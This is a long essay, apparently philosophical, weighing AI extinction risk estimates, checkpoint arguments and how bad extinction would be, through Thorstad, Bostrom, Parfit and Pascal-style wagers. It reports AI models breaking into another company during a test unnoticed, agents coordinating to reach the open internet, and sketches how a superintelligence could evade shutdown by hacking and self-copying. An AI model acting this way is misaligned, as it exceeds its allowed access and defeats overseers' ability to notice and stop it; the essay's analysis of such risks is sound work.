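Cappelen and colleagues' doubts about harmless goals rest partly on the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that AIs with very different goals might all pursue things like money, computing power and not being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many purposes but denies that this is enough to support the argument for extinction. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument needs AIs to pursue power so far that they permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks nobody has shown that they would.

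Thorstad considers the evidence that training can go wrong. One system, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These were very simple systems, and he argues that language models understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

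The bank example is convincing, because an AI that slightly overvalues something harmless is not going to take over the world for it. The GPT-4o test is much weaker evidence, because a system can give the right answer in conversation and behave differently during a long task. Thorstad himself notes that an AI that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to tell them. He also aims to show only that the leading arguments fail to establish their conclusion. That is a good reason to reject near certainty, but not to lower an estimate from 10% to 0.1%, because an unproven conclusion may still have a substantial chance of being true.

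Thorstad's argument also gives no reason to worry less about people who misuse an obedient AI, like the doomsday cult in Nielsen's example. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who easily turned a system for designing medicines into one that generated thousands of possible chemical weapons.

### Would people stop it in time?

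Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers give a more practical reason for optimism in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would want to keep them alive, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that give them oxygen. It could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Robotics is developing much more slowly than software, and each step towards such an economy, or towards giving AI control of weapons, would give people a chance to reconsider. The researchers don't rule out extinction, but argue that people would see it becoming a serious possibility well in advance.

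Swoboda and colleagues call these opportunities checkpoints and doubt that the ones after superintelligence would work. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into military networks instead of waiting for permission to use them, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. In 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause, and no leading company took part.

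Their reply is more convincing for some checkpoints than for others. Hacking might give an AI access to weapons, but not a chip industry that runs without people. The dependence on people that Richards and colleagues describe is therefore an obstacle for an AI that is trying to outlive humanity. It is less of an obstacle for an AI that can wait until the factories run themselves, and it is no obstacle for a human group that uses AI to make a virus.

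The evidence about cooperation has also changed since 2023. According to Insider.gr, Altman told his staff in September 2026 that he was open to slowing down, and Amodei publicly called for slower development. This makes the early checkpoint look somewhat less hopeless. But the United States and China would also have to agree, and Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that competition between the two countries could push both to neglect safety (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

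### What the events of 2026 add

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. According to Insider.gr, the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in, and other developers soon admitted to similar incidents. OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later described how hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

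These incidents bear on the last two objections. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, once dismissed the danger by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Here the people in charge did not notice at first. The incident is also evidence against treating a model's good answers in conversation as a guide to how it will act. But nobody died, people did find out, and METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Thorstad asks for evidence of AI pursuing power over humanity, and this falls far short of that.

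How much the incidents should change an estimate depends on how much more likely they would be if AI were going to destroy humanity than if it weren't. If they would be twice as likely, someone who started at 10% should go up to about 18%, and someone who started at 1% to about 2%. A factor much larger than two would be hard to justify, because careless testing and faults that developers can fix would also produce incidents like these. The incidents might even reduce the danger, if Cappelen and colleagues are right that accidents make a ban more likely.

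Warnings from people inside the field are another kind of evidence. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Such a loss of control need not end in extinction. Critics often suspect that these warnings are advertising, but Swoboda and colleagues answer that executives in dangerous industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down. People who work on the newest systems may also have seen results that outsiders haven't. But they read the same arguments and talk to one another,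 so ten similar warnings from them are much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

### Using a number nobody can check

There are good reasons to distrust even the best surveys. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and they gave this an even chance by 2042. When it asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later, though the two events sound almost the same. Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes that misunderstandings have made people underrate its methods. She may be right, but even a perfect sample would show only what AI researchers believe.

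Agreement from other sources does not make the 10% estimate more reliable. When researchers put AI Impacts' question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 language models, the answers also centred on 10%, but language models learn from what people write, and people have written a great deal about this figure.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument for such doubts in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A probability can come from past cases, as it does for car insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as it does for asteroids. Extinction from AI has neither, so estimates of it rest on personal judgement. A forecaster's good record does little to support that judgement, because it comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and skill at those may not carry over to rare events. Humanity's survival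 wouldn't show whose estimate was right either, since it would be consistent with a risk of 0.1% and with a risk of 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should present 10% as a measurement. But governments may not be able to ignore such estimates, because allowing development to continue also relies on a judgement that the risk is low enough. Swoboda and colleagues instead treat the uncertainty as more reason to consider drastic steps. They argue that Hinton and the AI researcher Yann LeCun disagree so widely that at least one of them must be badly wrong, and that this should make us less confident that humanity can identify the danger in time. Their argument goes too far if it means that ignorance always favours drastic steps, since those have downsides that people may also misjudge.

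A rough estimate can still be enough for a decision. With a safe status quo, the risk cut-off is 33% if the gain from superintelligence is half as large as the loss from extinction, and estimates of 0.38%, 3% and 10% all fall below it. If the loss is a thousand times the gain, the cut-off is about 0.1%, and all three estimates are above it. In each case, people holding these estimates would agree on what to do, even though the highest estimate is 26 times the lowest. If the loss were twenty times the gain, the cut-off would be just under 5%, so they would disagree, and better evidence about the probability would matter a great deal.

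The estimates are unreliable, but that doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Even the strong optimist in Cappelen and colleagues' table, who is 90% confident in each of four separate protections, arrives at a risk of one in ten thousand. People also can't pick whatever numbers they like, because their estimates have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives a 10% chance to extinction within ten years, and the same chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment at any time, must believe that all the danger will be over in a decade and that AI will never permanently disempower people without killing them.

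## How bad extinction by AI would be

People who agree that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction can still disagree about how much to give up to prevent it, because they may disagree about how bad extinction would be. Almost everyone accepts that if a superintelligence killed all 8.2 billion people now alive, their suffering and early deaths would be terrible. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025) calls this the consensus view in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. People disagree about whether extinction would be bad for any other reason, and if so, how much worse that would make it.

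### Dying out and being gone

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process in which the last people die, from being extinct, the state of the world once nobody is left. This resembles the difference between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding that they will no longer exist.

On an equivalence view, extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct. On a further-loss view, the absence of people afterwards makes it worse. On a pro-extinctionist view, a world without people would be better than the present one, though most people who hold this view condemn killing anyone to bring it about. These views differ on how bad extinction would be, depending on how a superintelligence ends humanity.

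| How humanity ends | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacks with drones and engineered diseases | Terrible | Terrible, and the lost future makes it worse | Terrible while it happens, but the world is better afterwards |
| AI kills everyone instantly and painlessly | Very bad, if death harms the person who dies | Very bad | Bad because it cuts lives short, but the world is better afterwards |
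| AI persuades everyone, with good arguments, not to have children | Not bad | Very bad | An improvement |

Equivalence theorists disagree about whether a painless extinction would be bad. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't harm anyone, because a dead person is no longer there to be harmed. An equivalence theorist who agrees with him should find nothing bad in a painless extinction. Most people disagree with Epicurus, because they think someone murdered in their sleep has lost something.

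Torres broadly accepts the equivalence view but still sees very strong reasons to prevent extinction. Eight billion deaths are more than anyone can imagine, and people tend to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. The last people might also suffer in ways that victims of smaller disasters do not. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), the only survivor of a pandemic mourns science, poetry and laughter as well as other people. People might despair if they knew for months that humanity was ending, but they would experience much less of this extra suffering if an AI killed everyone within minutes.

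Further-loss theorists disagree about what the additional evil is. Many think it is the loss of the happiness that future people would have enjoyed. Others regret that humanity would never finish projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or that great works of art would decay. Hans Jonas, who proposed the heuristics of fear, thought that morality would disappear, because humans are the only creatures known to be capable of taking responsibility for what they do. The amount of lost happiness grows with the number of people who would have lived, but an unfinished theory is a single loss regardless of how many people would have read it. So someone can hold a further-loss view without thinking that extinction is trillions of times worse than the deaths it involves.

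The best-known argument for human extinction comes from the philosopher David Benatar. An empty world would contain neither pleasure nor pain. Benatar thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit, while the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody exists to miss it. But if the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists, the absence of pleasure can presumably be bad when nobody exists. In any case, Benatar accepts only an extinction in which people choose not to have children, so his argument does not justify AI companies in risking anyone's life.

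### The last one per cent

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to the Effective Altruism Forum page *Derek Parfit*, he believed most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger.

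With today's population, the smaller war would kill about 8.12 billion people, and the larger one would kill another 82 million. Measured in deaths, the step from peace to the smaller war is 99 times as large as the step from the smaller war to the larger one. Parfit can be right only if the last 82 million deaths also cause a further loss that is worse than eight billion deaths. He thought they do, because the people who might have descended from the survivors would never live. An equivalence theorist has to reject this, because they hold that the last 1% of deaths is no worse than any other 1%.

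Parfit's comparison also depends on what the survivors can do. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward*, a post on an Oxford ethics blog, restates it assuming that civilisation could, and probably would, recover from the first war. Recovery is plausible after a war, because wars end, but less plausible after a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that still exists afterwards. If the superintelligence left 82 million people alive but never let them rebuild, the further loss would be nearly as great as if it had killed them too. This is one reason to care about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and it makes the surveys that ask about both together somewhat less confusing than they look.

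### Counting the people who might have lived

The size of the further loss depends on how many future people there could be. The astronomer Carl Sagan made an early estimate in 1983. If humanity lasts another ten million years, the population stays constant and people live for 100 years on average, there could be 500 trillion more people. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gave a larger figure that still leaves out settling space and minds running on computers. A billion people living on Earth at any one time, for a billion years, with lives of 100 years each, comes to

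10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 100 = 10¹⁶ lives.

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸. In the passage that Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes from the paper, Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by this amount is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

On this count, the deaths of everyone now alive make up less than a millionth of the loss. Estimates that include settling space are far higher. Torres cites an estimate of at least 10⁵⁸ people, most of them digital. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), a blogger's defence of this kind of reasoning, uses 10⁵² as an example.

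Even 10⁵⁸ is finite, so the calculation makes the loss astronomical but not infinite. In *High risk, low reward*, the 2023 paper behind the blog post, Thorstad notes that humanity can reach only a finite part of space, so it is unclear whether it could ever produce infinite value. Whether a small chance of an infinite loss should count anyway is a separate question.

An astronomical loss can make the risk cut-off extremely low. Suppose success would make life 50% better for the 8.2 billion people now alive and do nothing for anyone else. The gain is then worth 4.1 billion lives and the loss about 10¹⁶, so the cut-off is about one in 2.4 million. But if success would make every later life 50% better too, the gain grows with the loss, and the cut-off goes back to 33%. Counting future people therefore favours caution only if they would still get most of the benefits of AI after a delay, as Bostrom's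 argument in *Astronomical Waste* implies.

All of this assumes an impersonal view, on which it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. On a person-affecting view, nobody is worse off for never having been born. The philosopher Jan Narveson concluded that people have no duty to keep humanity going if everyone would rather not have children. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. Sidgwick's conclusion is uncomfortable because few people think a childless couple has done anything even slightly wrong, and Narveson's because it seems too quick to say that nothing would be lost if the present generation were the last. Someone unsure between the two views could give future lives some weight, but even a weight of one in a thousand leaves the equivalent of ten trillion lives.

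### Whether the future would have been long anyway

Bostrom's calculation assumes that humanity would last for a billion years if it survived. Thorstad's paper examines what happens if the danger continues. Its simplest model comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and in every century humanity has the same probability r of dying out. Call the expected value of the whole future V. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gets the value of the century, v, and then faces a future just like the one it faced before, which is again worth V. So

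V = (1 − r) × (v + V),

and solving for V gives

V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the extinction risk is 20% per century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. The probability of surviving this century goes up by f × r. Surviving it is worth v + V, which works out at v/r. The gain is therefore

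f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut removes more of it, but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel exactly. The table shows this for a cut of one tenth.

| Risk per century | Increase in the probability of survival | Value of surviving this century | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
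| 20% | 2 percentage points | 5v | 0.1v |
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 50v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | 1,000v | 0.1v |

Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century. With Bostrom's population of a billion and a risk of 20% per century, surviving is worth five billion lives. Lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 50 lives, compared with a hundred million in Bostrom's result.

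Thorstad finds that more generous assumptions help less than one might expect. If each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times as much as this one, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5v. If every century is instead equally valuable, but people could cut the risk by a tenth in all future centuries, that would be worth about 0.56v. High risk limits the value in both cases, so people who think humanity is in great danger in every century should not also think its future is astronomically valuable.

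The result changes if the danger is temporary. Sagan called the present a "time of perils", the period between a civilisation learning how to destroy itself and learning how not to. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v, or 160v if the later risk is only 0.01%. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, the gain falls to 0.4v, because humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving that long. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend with one who faces the same risk for a year. It makes sense for the first person to spend a lot on protection, while the second should probably enjoy the time they have.

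Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall quickly enough. Settling other planets, for instance, would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop an AI that could take over the Earth. The possibility that matters most for a dispute about AI is that advanced AI itself could end the dangerous period, but Thorstad sets it aside, saying that it raises too many questions for one paper.

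*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that superintelligence differs from asteroids and nuclear weapons, which remain a threat for as long as they exist. Superintelligence might kill everyone when it arrives, but if humanity survives its arrival, or if nobody can build it, the danger from it may be over. A friendly superintelligence might also protect people from every other danger. The post puts the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at five or ten per cent. When a commenter asked why it should not be 0.5%, the only answer was that the figure was a subjective judgement.

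But the exact number hardly matters. If survivors have a 5% chance of Bostrom's billion years, lowering the risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth five million lives. If the chance is 0.5%, it is worth half a million. The value falls to Thorstad's 50 lives only if we put the chance of lasting safety at less than one in a million. His model is right about a world in which the danger never ends, but nobody can be that sure of living in one. The model does show that people who say the risk from AI is high and the future is immensely valuable rely on an unstated premise, that later centuries have a reasonable chance of being much safer. They should defend it.

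Thorstad told Vanderbilt University that his argument does not entirely remove the need to take existential threats seriously. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people even if humanity had no long future to lose.

### AIs as heirs

An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave an empty future, but an AI that killed everyone might go on to build its own civilisation. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett therefore argues that extinction by AI would be terrible, because billions of people would die, but not astronomically bad. If the AIs that replaced them had good lives, most of the value that Bostrom counts would still exist. Barnett compares this to each generation dying and leaving the world to new people. Someone who wants as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, has no reason to prefer a human future to an equally happy one full of AIs. Barnett thinks people who do prefer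 the human future are favouring their own species.

One objection is that AI lives might have no value. If AIs are not conscious, they could cover the galaxy in machines with nobody there to enjoy it. Or they might be conscious but miserable, or care only about things that make nobody's life better. Barnett accepts that this is possible, but says that people who want to delay AI rarely offer evidence for it, and that many of them think AIs could well be conscious. He recommends suspending judgement, because an AI civilisation might be better or worse than a human one.

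But suspending judgement does not support his conclusion. If we expect the AI future to be worth a fraction q of the human one, the further loss is (1 − q) × 10¹⁶ lives.

| Value of the AI future compared with the human one (q) | Further loss, in lives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 quadrillion |
| 0.5 | 5 quadrillion |
| 0.99 | 100 trillion |
| 1 | None |

Even if q is 99%, the further loss is about 12,000 times the number of people now alive. It falls below the 8.2 billion deaths only if q is within about a millionth of 1. If q is greater than 1 by more than that, replacing humanity would be an astronomical gain, which Barnett does not claim either. He could treat q as 1 on average only if the evidence for a loss and for a gain balanced exactly, and it doesn't. We know that people can have good lives but not that AIs can. An AI that had killed eight billion people would also have shown how little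 it cared about other minds, which is some evidence about how it would treat the minds it created later. Barnett has a good reason to think the loss is smaller than the one an asteroid would cause, perhaps much smaller, but not to leave it out.

Barnett's argument also matters less to anyone who isn't trying to maximise happiness. A person might want human music, families and languages to continue because they love them, just as they might want their own child to survive even if another child would be equally happy. He is right that this is a form of partiality, but it is not obviously a mistake.

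Some definitions of human extinction, like Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, make this disagreement hard to see. Torres points out that the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones, which could include the AIs that killed everyone. Two people who both say that human extinction must never happen may therefore want very different futures.

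### Futures that are neither excellent nor worthless

The AI-successor argument is one example of a more general problem. Bostrom's case for putting safety first is strongest if almost every possible future is either extremely good or nearly worthless, because avoiding an existential catastrophe would then secure almost everything that matters. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that futures probably do not divide so sharply into these two groups.

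One reason to expect a sharp division is that any society that survives long enough might work out what is good and pursue it. But a dictator who could hold power forever might work it out and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change their mind. Another reason is that the best use of resources might be so much better than anything else that every other use counts for almost nothing. Forethought is undecided on whether this is true, but argues that it wouldn't produce a sharp division anyway, because different groups could settle different parts of space, some using them wonderfully and others badly, and the total value could then fall anywhere in between.

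This means that the loss from extinction is the average value of all the futures that survival might have led to, not the value of the best one. It also means that some ways of preventing extinction would do more harm than good. In Forethought's example, terrorists have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would remove that danger, but it would also make the whole future afterwards 5% worse by limiting freedom and diversity. If a future with neither extinction nor a world government is worth 100, the average value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The same arithmetic applies to a permanent ban on AI that required permanent surveillance, but it gives no reason to object to a 20-year ban, because 20 worse years would hardly matter in a future of a billion years.

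A third reason for expecting two groups is that value might have a ceiling. Forethought describes a society in which a hundred billion very happy people live at any one time, free and at peace on a restored Earth. Few people would swap it for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If this society is nearly as good as possible, adding 10⁵⁸ digital people would improve it very little. Extinction would then still be very bad, but not astronomically bad, even on a further-loss view.

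But if value has a ceiling, the universe might already be near it because enough happy people exist elsewhere, such as on distant planets. Humanity's future would then add almost nothing. It seems absurd that how bad our extinction would be should depend on whether aliens are happy.

### Fates worse than extinction

There may be no limit to how bad things can get, even if there is a limit to how good they can get. Forethought imagines a future in which the resources of the whole solar system keep an enormous number of beings alive in excruciating pain. A future with ten times as many seems many times worse, perhaps ten times, and one could always add more. Extinction would be better than such a future on almost any view that gives weight to suffering. It would also be better for the victims if their lives contained nothing but pain.

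Extinction is therefore not the lowest point on the scale, and the simple model of the gamble has to allow for outcomes below zero. Suppose the status quo is worth 1, success is worth 1.5 and extinction is worth 0. Building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of extinction, well below the 33% cut-off. Now add a 1% risk of a future with lasting suffering, worth −H. The expected utility of building is

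0.89 × 1.5 + 0.10 × 0 − 0.01 × H = 1.335 − 0.01 × H,

and this is less than 1 if H is more than 33.5. So if the suffering would be at least 34 times as bad as the present world is good, a 1% chance of it is enough to turn a good gamble into a bad one. Extinction is ten times as likely in this example, and yet the less likely outcome decides the matter.

H may not be small. Forethought estimates that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system is already nearly as good as any future can be, while suffering can grow with every star devoted to it, the worst future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Even a one in 10²² chance of that future would then make humanity's survival bad on average. Forethought takes this as a reason to doubt that value has such a low limit, rather than to welcome extinction. That seems right, because a view on which one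 extremely unlikely hell outweighs every realistic future gives no useful guidance about those futures.

Outcomes with more ordinary probabilities are harder to dismiss. An AI with no interest in people would probably have little reason to torture them, since killing or ignoring them would be easier. The danger of suffering is greater if someone cruel controls the AI, or if it creates vast numbers of conscious minds and doesn't care how they feel. Some outcomes fall between these and extinction, such as a superintelligence keeping a few people alive the way humans keep giant pandas. Most of those people might prefer that to dying, even though humanity would have lost nearly all its potential.

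A human tyranny could cause lasting suffering even if we refuse to build AI. If building AI and refusing to build it carry the same 1% risk of such suffering, the term 0.01 × H appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Someone who fears such a future more than extinction therefore has to compare how likely it is with AI and without it. AI might make it more likely by giving a tyrant guards who never disobey and never die, or less likely by ending the scarcity that people fight over.

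## Whether unbounded stakes make the probability irrelevant

However large a finite loss is, it can count for little if it is improbable enough. Some people think that extinction is a different kind of loss, so bad that nobody needs to ask how likely it is. The clearest argument for this is Leben's version of Pascal's wager, which has three premises:

1. A plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit.
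2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

It follows that no finite benefit could justify building advanced AI.

Leben thinks Pascal's original wager fails. Two of the usual objections to it hardly affect the AI version. People can't make themselves believe in God for the sake of a reward, and perhaps it would be wrong to try, but they can decide not to build a machine because of what it might do. The other two objections do apply to the AI version. Infinite utility may not make sense, and Pascal overlooked the other gods who might punish people for believing in the wrong one.

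The claim that AI might destroy humanity is the easiest of the three to accept, since few of the estimates discussed earlier are close to zero. The claim that the loss would be infinite is harder to accept. Leben says only that it would "perhaps" be infinite, because extinction would destroy everything people know and care about. But someone who loses all their money has not lost an infinite amount, and even the estimate of 10⁵⁸ future people is finite.

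A defender of the wager could reply that the future might be infinite, even if it probably isn't. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives an example based on an idea of the physicist Freeman Dyson. In the very distant future, positronium, an exotic form of matter, might be used to run happy minds forever. Our universe probably has the wrong structure for this, but nobody can be certain. *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) argues that it would be irrational to give every infinite outcome a probability of zero, partly because many astrophysicists now believe that the universe is infinite. So there is at least a tiny chance that extinction would mean the loss of infinite value.

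The probability seems not to matter because infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, but this also causes the trouble.

### Infinity on both sides

If an infinite future is possible, AI might help people reach it. Suppose that building superintelligence leads either to an infinite gain or, with probability p, to an infinite loss. The expected utility of building it is then

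(1 − p) × ∞ + p × (−∞) = ∞ − ∞,

which has no value. It isn't zero either. If we take all the whole numbers away from the whole numbers, nothing is left, but if we take away only the even ones, infinitely many odd ones remain. In both cases we took an infinite collection from an infinite collection. The wager therefore gives no answer as soon as the benefits might be infinite too, whether p is 1% or 99%.

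Everyday choices have the same problem. Someone who crosses a street might be run over, and might otherwise have gone on to prevent a catastrophe or cause one. Staying on the pavement has similar remote consequences. A ban on AI might leave humanity defenceless against some other threat, or lead to a world tyranny that never ends. If any chance of an infinite loss, however implausible, is a decisive reason against an act, then there is a decisive reason against every option, including doing nothing.

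Suppose, in the wager's favour, that only building AI could cause an infinite loss, and that the chance is 10%. A government could hold a lottery with a million tickets and allow AI only if one particular ticket is drawn. Philosophers call choosing by chance like this a mixed strategy. The chance of catastrophe would fall to one in ten million, but one ten-millionth of an infinite loss is still infinite, so the lottery has the same expected utility as building AI straight away. By the same arithmetic, a safety measure that cut the risk from 10% to 0.01% would have no value. This is an odd result for people who fear AI, since they want to make catastrophe less likely.

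The philosopher Alan Hájek has considered the view that all options with some chance of an infinite reward are equally good. Beckstead and Thomas reject it. If one option never turns out worse than another, and sometimes brings an infinite reward where the other brings a finite one, it seems obviously better. So we should conclude that multiplying by infinity is a bad way to compare options, rather than that the options are equal.

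### Making the probability matter again

Leben's plausibility requirement avoids some of these problems, since it excludes crossing the street as well as the Large Hadron Collider. But Leben doesn't say how probable a plausible event has to be. If the minimum is one in a million, a risk slightly above it outweighs the end of all disease, and a slightly smaller risk is ignored. Under the requirement, a 20% risk is also no worse than a 1% risk, since both are plausible. And people could get around the requirement by dividing a risk into parts. If ten thousand laboratories each ran an experiment with just under a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity, each could call its own risk implausible, although the total risk would be almost 1%.

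A better repair is to compare the probabilities of the infinite outcomes. When two options both risk an infinite loss, the one less likely to cause it is better. The government's lottery is then far better than building AI, and so is the safety measure.

This changes what follows from Leben's second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built superintelligence. The two infinite losses now cancel only if they are equally likely, not whenever both are plausible. If building AI carries a 10% risk, humanity should never build it if the risk of never building it is 2%, but should build it if that risk is 12%, even if AI has no other benefits. Beckstead and Thomas think it may be reasonable to give infinite outcomes the same probability when someone is choosing between cake and ice cream. But people have much evidence about AI that bears differently on each option, so it would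 be a remarkable coincidence if the two probabilities were exactly equal.

Leben also overlooks the option of delay. He illustrates the second catastrophe with Isaac Asimov's story *The Last Question* (1956), in which humanity relies on AI and faces the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy will remain. The heat death is so far away that waiting another century to build AI would make almost no difference to whether humanity survives it, so the case for building AI soon has to rest on nearer threats.

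Leben applies the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that they have kept the peace between large states since 1945. If it is plausible both that the weapons will destroy humanity and that a war without them would, then keeping them and giving them up each risk an infinite loss. Leben doesn't endorse Waltz's claim. The example shows how easily one can construct such an argument for almost any dangerous technology, and how little it settles until someone says which catastrophe is more likely.

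Comparing probabilities has a serious problem of its own. It makes finite goods matter only when the chances of infinite outcomes are exactly equal, which implies that humanity should let a billion people die to lower the chance of an infinite loss by one in a trillion. It also doesn't settle what to do when one option has a higher chance of both an infinite gain and an infinite loss. Suppose building AI has a 40% chance of the gain and a 10% chance of the loss, while not building it has a 20% chance of the gain and a 2% chance of the loss. Subtracting the chance of loss from the chance of gain gives 30% for building and 18% for not building, which favours building if the loss is as large as the gain. If the loss is more than 2.5 times the gain, not building is better, but it is hard to say what "2.5 times" means when both are infinite.

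So infinite stakes do not make the probability irrelevant. Either the options can't be compared at all, or tiny differences in probability outweigh everything else.

### Muggers and positronium

Most people who think extinction is astronomically bad claim only that there is no limit to how valuable the future could be, not that anything is infinite. Tiny probabilities can cause trouble here too, as in the puzzle known as Pascal's mugging. In Bostrom's 2009 story, a stranger in an alley tells Pascal that he has magical powers and will give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in exchange for his wallet. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story.

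That is 10¹⁸ days. If Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, he should hand it over unless the chance that the stranger is telling the truth is below one in 10¹⁸. Suppose Pascal thinks it is one in 10²⁰. The stranger can promise a thousand times as many days, which raises the expected gain from a hundredth of a day to ten days.

Pascal could reply that he should believe a bigger promise less. If each tenfold increase in the promise makes it a hundred times less credible, raising the offer makes the deal worse. To rely on this reply, he would have to be confident that the probability keeps falling faster than the promise grows, however much the stranger offers. Russell has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility, and explores how far this would help Pascal avoid future muggings.

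In Wilkinson's case, which doesn't involve a mugger, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that provides bednets, which will certainly prevent one death from malaria. Or the donor can fund research into positronium, which has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to an infinite number of happy lives. Someone who maximises expected value has to fund the research, even if the number of lives is finite, as long as it is large enough.

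Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of an enormous enough value outweighs any certain modest good. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive but defends it, partly because people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that one in a million is "basically zero", but a weaker reason to accept a gamble at one in 10¹⁰⁰, since people who can't tell such probabilities apart may not understand the prize either.

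The probability matters even to a fanatic, because for any finite prize, however large, some probability is too low to make it worth pursuing. Evidence can therefore change a fanatic's mind about a finite prize, but, as Beckstead and Thomas point out, only absolute proof could change the mind of someone pursuing an infinite one.

### Fifty thousand good deals

Rejecting fanaticism is difficult. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years, with a probability 0.1% lower again, and continues like this for 50,000 trades.

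| Trades accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99.0% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | About 1 in 5 × 10²¹ |

Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and its probability by 0.999, yet anyone who accepts every trade will almost certainly die immediately.

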